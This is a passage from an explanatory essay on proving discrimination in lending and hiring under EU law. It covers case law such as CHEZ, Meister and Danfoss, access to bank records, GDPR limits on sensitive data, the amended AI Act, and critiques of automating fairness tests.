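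Statistics can also support a claim of direct discrimination, usually alongside other evidence. Ringelheim gives the example of an employer who has hired few or no workers of the complainant's origin over a long period. In 2016, France's Court of Cassation held that research showing frequent discriminatory identity checks by the police could shift the burden of proof when combined with witness reports.

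The EU Court took a similar approach in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district and 1.7 metres above the ground elsewhere. The Court told the national judge to consider all the circumstances, including the company's remarks about Roma and its failure to produce evidence of the tampering it alleged. A large diff would likewise be more persuasive if a loan officer had asked the complainant whether she planned to have children.

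#### The French panel method

Of the methods Ringelheim describes, the French "panel method" is the most similar to a neighbour comparison. Trade unionists began to use it in the 1990s to show that employers had held back their careers. An analyst compares a worker's career with those of colleagues at the same employer and looks for a gap that opens after the worker is elected as a union representative. Complainants later used the method in cases about sex and, less often, origin, including one brought by Moroccan workers against the national railway company. The Court of Cassation and the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, both accept that the method can raise a presumption of discrimination.

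French courts have accepted a comparison between one person and a small group drawn from an employer's records, which is encouraging for the neighbour method. But a panel of colleagues is easier to defend, because a judge can check whether two workers joined in the same year and at the same grade, whereas a distance of 0.29 combines several differences under weights that somebody chose. A panel can also show that a worker's career slowed after a particular event, while a single loan refusal has no earlier period for comparison. An analyst who wants to persuade a court should probably set out each neighbour's actual income, savings and decision, and put the distances in an appendix.

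### Getting hold of the records

A rejected applicant knows her own income and the bank's answer, but the program needs the same information about every other applicant, and only the bank has it.

The EU Court considered a much smaller request in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer whose degree the German authorities had recognised, applied for a job at Speech Design, a German company. The company rejected her, republished the advertisement, and rejected her again. It never invited her to an interview or gave a reason. She alleged discrimination based on sex, age and origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job.

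According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), EU law gave Meister no right to know even whether the company had hired anyone. But a refusal to grant any access to information may be one of the factors that raise a presumption of discrimination. Ringelheim adds that the refusal is not sufficient by itself. The national court could also consider that Meister's qualifications matched the advertisement and that she got no interview.

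The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Mengozzi, had warned that an employer who discloses nothing can make its decisions "virtually unchallengeable". The ruling reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If a bank refuses to release its records, a woman with an excellent application may benefit from the inference, but a woman with an average one has little other evidence to combine with it, though she most needs to know how the bank treated similar men.

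A bank can also avoid the inference by disclosing a little information. In *Kelly* (2011), a man who was refused a university place claimed to be better qualified than a woman who was given one. The university gave him redacted information and withheld the rest as confidential, and the Court held that he had no general right to see the other applicants' qualifications. A neighbour search can still work on redacted records, because the program needs incomes and decisions but not names. But a combination of exact income, age, job and postcode may identify somebody even without a name.

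The Court was stricter in *Danfoss*, which concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. If women show that their average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, an employer with a totally opaque system has to prove that it did not discriminate. A similar rule for opaque lending decisions would help applicants, but they would still need the average refusal rates.

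In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), an indirect discrimination case, the Court let workers use national employment statistics when they couldn't get figures for the people directly concerned. National statistics don't help with a neighbour search, because they don't show how this bank treated anybody. A complainant will usually need a court or public body with power to order disclosure of the bank's records.

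If a model made the decision, the refused woman might not need other people's records. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that people who contest an automated decision have to detect the error themselves, and propose letting these people query the model a limited number of times. She could then resubmit her own application as a man's.

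### Recording the protected characteristic

The program also needs data on which applicants belong to the protected group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a test for sex discrimination is legally much easier than one for ethnic discrimination. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in a legal claim, but the exception doesn't help if nobody recorded the data.

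National rules can be stricter. According to Ringelheim, France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of discrimination may use objective information, such as names and geographic origin, but not data on race or ethnicity. Sorting people by name puts some in the wrong group, which tends to understate discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of minority applicants and 30% of similar majority applicants, and one person in five in each name-based group belongs to the other. The measured refusal rates are then 54% and 36%, so the measured gap is 18 percentage points instead of 30.

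#### What the AI Act now allows

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to deployers (organisations that use an AI system). A bank that uses a scoring model may therefore process data on ethnic origin to check for discrimination, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

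The bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must secure the sensitive data, give no other party access, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended strict limits of this kind in January 2026.

These conditions suit an internal audit better than a lawsuit. Article 4a gives the bank no basis for passing the data to a complainant's expert. Once the bank corrects a bias, it must delete the data, so an applicant whom the bias had already harmed may lose the evidence. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might let her expert use the data, but only if they still exist.

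Article 4a also "does not create any obligation" for deployers to look for bias, so a bank worried about what it might find can choose not to check. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, will have to examine their data for bias, but the 2026 regulation postponed this duty to 2 December 2027.

Searching records of purely human decisions raises a further problem, because Article 4a of the AI Act doesn't clearly cover it. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and a loan officer doesn't fit that definition. Article 4a might apply if a bank were using its loan officers' old decisions to train a model. Otherwise the bank needs a basis in the GDPR,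 which may itself change. In July 2026, DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that a wider proposal on data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process.

### The argument against automating equality law

Even with complete records, a program might be unsuited to answering a legal question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European equality law depends too much on context to automate. Judges decide case by case who belongs in the disadvantaged and comparator groups, how serious the harm is, and which statistics are relevant. Legislators left these questions open so that courts could take account of circumstances, and a developer who settles them in code makes decisions that belong to judges.

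The neighbour method requires decisions of this kind about whether a bank may count part-time work against applicants, how similar two people must be, and how large a gap matters. The criticism seems right about the 2011 repair, which changes refusals to approvals without any legal assessment of the individual cases. It would also apply to a bank that treated a run with no flags as proof of compliance.

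One can reply that a flag only prompts an inquiry, and that people still decide what it means. In Ruggieri and Turini's process, for instance, the results go to a legal expert. This is a good answer when an equality body uses flags to choose which files to open. But the choices built into the program still affect who gets an inquiry, and a woman it doesn't flag may never get one. The reply is weaker still if a complainant presents the flag as a prima facie case, as Álvarez and Ruggieri envisage for their version, because shifting the burden of proof to the bank is much more serious than opening an inquiry.

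Wachter and colleagues want courts to use statistics because people who suffer discrimination by an algorithm may never notice it, with no hostile remark or obvious pattern to alert them. Without a common standard, companies can pick whichever measure makes them look best, so Wachter and colleagues propose a standard baseline, conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups after taking lawful attributes into account. Judges would all start from the same kind of evidence but remain free to interpret it.

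This is the group approach that Iritie and Lenders criticised for revealing too little about individuals. It is easier to standardise than a neighbour search, since it needs no distance function, and it fits the comparison in *Seymour-Smith* better. The two could be used together, with group figures showing whether a bank's decisions need explaining and a neighbour search finding the particular men a refused woman might compare herself with.

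### Who could use the method now

A bank's internal auditors are in the best position to check a comparison drawn from records, because they have the records and can look up the reasons for a refusal. They also have the least incentive to publish what they find, since a file of flagged refusals could become evidence against their employer.

Equality bodies, by contrast, have good reason to run the comparison but often lack the data. The *Handbook on Identifying and Using Equality Data in Legal Casework* (Ilieva, 2024), written for Equinet, recommends that they use data to decide what to investigate, make requests for information more precise, and choose cases for litigation. Depending on the country, an equality body may investigate complaints, decide them or bring them to court. A neighbour comparison is most useful at the investigation stage, where a false alarm takes up some staff time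 and investigators can ask the bank to explain each refusal.

Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies can also ask a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, for documentation that the Act requires. The authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists this oversight among the safeguards that the 2026 changes weaken or complicate. Going through another authority could cause delay, although equality bodies keep any power they already have to ask companies directly. A more basic limitation is that documentation about a model need not include the past applications that a neighbour search requires.

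Financial supervisors and labour inspectors may be able to obtain those applications under their own powers. A supervisor could run the same comparison at several banks, then ask each for the full files of a few flagged women and their nearest male neighbours. The files might show that a woman was refused because of a debt missing from the compared records, or that a loan officer overlooked a similar debt when a man applied.
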